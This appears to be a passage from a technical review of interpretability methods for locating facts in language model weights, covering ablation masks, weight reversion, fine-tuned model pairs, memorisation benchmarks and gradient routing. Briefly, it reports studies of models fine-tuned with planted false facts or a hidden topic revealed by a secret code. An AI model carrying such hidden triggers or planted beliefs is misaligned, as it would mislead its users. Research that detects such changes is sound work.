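The results for removal are in the first section. For the same facts about official languages, copying in the activations recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost with the placeholders.

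In the main experiment, the program couldn't select a component it had already assigned to another format, so the groups couldn't overlap. When Elhelo and colleagues dropped this rule, the neurons shared by two groups still made up only 5 per cent of the neurons in the two groups combined. For two groups of 1,000, that means about 95 shared neurons, compared with about 8 for random groups from the same layers. So the formats rely on mostly different neurons but share a small number.

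Elhelo and colleagues argue that this rules out a single store of facts with separate machinery for reading it in each format. Removing part of such a store should harm a fact in every format, and removing the machinery for one format should harm every fact in that format, but removing their groups did neither. However, the search penalised both kinds of harm, so it would have avoided a shared store if there were one. The result does establish that something specific to one fact in one format contributes to the answer. They leave open whether a second search in the same format would find another, equally effective group. If it did, the separate groups might reflect general redundancy more than any difference between formats.

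A model can also partly compensate for the loss of a group. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model tested on facts about landmarks, removing the group for a format cut accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. When it reasoned, the model seems to have also used groups for other formats. Removing whichever of those groups had the largest effect cut accuracy by at most 8 per cent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 per cent with reasoning. A mask for direct answers therefore doesn't include everything in the model that can supply the fact.

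The search takes about five GPU-hours per fact, or \$10 at the price used earlier. This is far cheaper than retraining, but it answers a narrower question.

### When the model can't answer but the fact remains

Removal tests count a fact as gone when the model stops giving the right answer. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) show why this can mislead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When the training text repeated each fact in the same words, the finished model answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46 per cent correctly.

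They also recorded the log probability of a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact, yet a median of 69 per cent of the original gain in log probability remained. The weights had kept a trace of the fact, but the questions didn't detect it. A mask that stops a model from answering might likewise only block access to the fact without removing it.

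In another experiment, they trained the model on one fact, then on ten more, and tested it on the first. Accuracy was 8 or 9 per cent when the ten later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 per cent when they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Whether a model can recall a fact therefore depends partly on weights adjusted during training on something else.

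Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, give an even clearer example. They trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy's training text gave these facts only as statements, while the other's also gave them in four other forms, such as questions. They then trained both copies identically on a second set of capitals, all written as statements. After "The capital of X is", each copy gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. After "- Capital of X:", a form that was in neither copy's training, the copy with the varied training was right 97.7 per cent of the time and the other was never right.

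The second copy had learned the new capitals, though. When Jang and colleagues replaced only the hidden state before the answer with the one from the ordinary statement, its accuracy on the new form rose from zero to 96.3 per cent. Quadrupling the training steps on the new facts had not raised it.

The ideal experiment would compare the first copy with a twin that never trained on the new capitals. Both would already have the weights that let the model answer in the new form, because it learned those earlier from different facts. Subtracting one's weights from the other's wouldn't reveal these shared weights, even though recall in that form depends on them.

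### Returning weights to their earlier values

The methods so far switch components off or overwrite them, so they compare the model with a damaged or edited version of itself. The two-run experiment compares it with a model that never saw the fact. After fine-tuning, such a model already exists, because the checkpoint from before fine-tuning hasn't seen the new facts. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before and $\theta_1$ the weights after. Choose a set of weights $S$, return those to their values in $\theta_0$, leave the others as they are in $\theta_1$, and call the result $\theta_S$. The loss in recall is

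$$f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_S).$$

If $S$ contains every weight, reverting $S$ undoes the whole behavioural effect of the fine-tuning. With a smaller $S$, the resulting change in behaviour shows how much of the effect depends on those weights having changed. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 2.0 to 2.1, reverting it undoes a change of 0.1, while setting it to zero also removes the 2.0 that the model had before it learned the fact. Weight reversion is the closest of these methods to the original question because it connects the parameter effect to the behavioural effect within a single pair of models.

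In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used reversion to explain why some ways of teaching facts work better than others. They invented 10,000 people with six attributes each, such as a job and a blood type. They trained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on everyone's biography, but on questions about only half of the people. Mixed training presented the biographies and questions together, while two-stage training presented the questions after the biographies. Accuracy on questions about the other half was more than 38 percentage points higher with mixed training.

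Zhang and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in weights that both kinds of text had changed. They tested this as follows:

1. For a sample of 20 people, add up each weight's gradients over fine-tuning, multiplied by the learning rate, once for the biographies and once for the questions. The weights near the top of both lists are the shared ones.
2. Learn a mask that keeps as few of the fine-tuned weights as possible, with all the others at their old values, while preserving 92 to 97 per cent of the model's performance.
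3. Return the shared weights to their old values, freeze them there, and search for the best mask again.
4. Compare the recall accuracy of the two masks.

In the Llama model with mixed training, the first mask kept 5.08 million weights, roughly one in 600. About 470,000 of those, or 9.3 per cent, were shared. Without the shared weights, the best mask lost over 59 per cent of the recall accuracy. The model with two-stage training had about 380,000 shared weights, which contributed 27.6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 58.2 points after mixed training.

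That concentration is striking but uncertain. Each list in the first step contained 100 million weights, so the shared set could be much larger than the 470,000 that also appeared in the mask. If step three reverted the whole shared set, the loss came from reverting that larger set. Zhang and colleagues also don't describe a control in which they revert the same number of randomly chosen weights from the mask. And the test covers 1,000 people at once, so the model may use these weights to answer any question about a biography, without storing anyone's blood type in them.

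The effect of changing one weight depends on the others, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the other 91 per cent of the weights account for the remaining 41 per cent of accuracy. Suppose the output is $uv$, and fine-tuning changes $u$ from 1 to 3 and $v$ from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. Returning $u$ alone to its original value lowers the output by 4, and returning $v$ alone lowers it by 3. These losses add up to 7, which is more than the gain of 5.

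The earlier checkpoint isn't quite a twin, because fine-tuning on biographies also teaches a model what biographies look like, and reverting the weights can undo that too. Nief and colleagues dealt with this by taking replacement weights from a model trained on text of the same form without the fact. For a fact learned in pretraining, an old checkpoint is a much poorer substitute, because it also lacks everything the model learned later. One would need a real twin run, but by the end of Speck and Shepard's runs the twins had diverged widely for reasons unrelated to the passage.

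### Pairs of models with a known difference

No one knows where an ordinary model stores the capital of France, so it's hard to tell whether a method has found the right place. To test a method on a known change, researchers can fine-tune a copy of a model on a chosen fact, give the method both versions, and check whether it detects the change.

In one experiment in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 8,860 news headlines and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each one, on 100 stories about the event that never gave the headline. They then used 8,760 of the copies to train a small add-on meant to make each copy state its own headline. With the add-on, the remaining 100 copies gave answers that scored 4.22 out of 5 for similarity to the true headline with one 4-billion-parameter model and 4.56 with another. Without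 it, the copies' answers scored 1.00.

A weight difference can therefore contain readable information about what changed, unlike the distances that Speck and Shepard measured. But the method didn't transfer to other kinds of change. With the first model, an add-on trained on headlines scored only 1.22 on copies with a hidden favourite topic, while one trained on such topics scored 4.76. In all 100 tests with each of five models, the method also failed to recover the secret code that made a copy reveal its topic. And it describes what changed without identifying the weights responsible.

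Fine-tuned pairs may also make the problem look easier than it is. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, including 20 with planted false facts. They ran each model and its original on ordinary web text and averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states over the first five tokens. This difference revealed the subject even though the text was unrelated to it. When they translated the difference into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top twenty tokens were relevant.

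They gave this information to an AI agent, which identified at least the broad subject or aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only question the models, up to 50 times, did so for 39 per cent.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same thing, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When they removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers the agent usually failed. In one small Llama model, though, the mixing also weakened the false facts.

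Goel and colleagues trained each copy on a hundred stories about a single event, and such concentrated training leaves strong traces in the weights. In web text, a fact appears among billions of unrelated sentences, so its traces should be much fainter. A method that works on Goel and colleagues' copies could still fail on facts from pretraining. Planting facts in ordinary training text, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, would be more realistic but much more expensive.

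### Planting a fact in chosen weights

Even with a fine-tuned pair, we know what the difference is about but not which of the changed weights matter. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) choose the location themselves. For their INJ benchmark, they train only a small, chosen set of weights on a new piece of text, keep the rest fixed, and test whether a localisation method can find that set. In a second benchmark, DEL, the method picks neurons for a passage the model memorised in ordinary training, and the researchers switch those neurons off to see whether the model can still reproduce the passage.

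According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the benchmarks showed that localisation methods can find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but that removing those neurons often also damages the model's memory of other passages.

INJ has the clearest ground truth of any test in this field, but it includes only the weights that training on the text changed. Recall may also depend on weights that stayed fixed, such as the attention weights that carry the subject's name to the right position. A method that correctly identified those weights would score lower on INJ. DEL tests which weights recall depends on, but it has no ground truth.

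Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds the location into training itself. The training program labels some of the text and, for that text, blocks the gradient to all but a chosen part of the network. With the simplest optimizer, the update for a labelled passage $z$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m(z) \odot g_t,$$

where $m(z)$ has a one for each weight that the passage may change and a zero for every other weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Other text can update the weights as usual. If the labelling is good, removing the chosen part afterwards should remove most of what the labelled text taught, without a search for where it went.

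For a single fact, it is hard to decide which documents to label. The rest of the network could still learn that Paris is the capital of France from an unlabelled sentence about the Seine. Researchers also can't apply gradient routing to a finished model, because they have to choose the facts and their location before training starts. They could use it to train a model in which the location of a fact is partly known, and then test tracing, masks and reversion on that model. This wouldn't show where an ordinary model stores the same fact, because the blocked gradients stop the model from storing it where it otherwise would.
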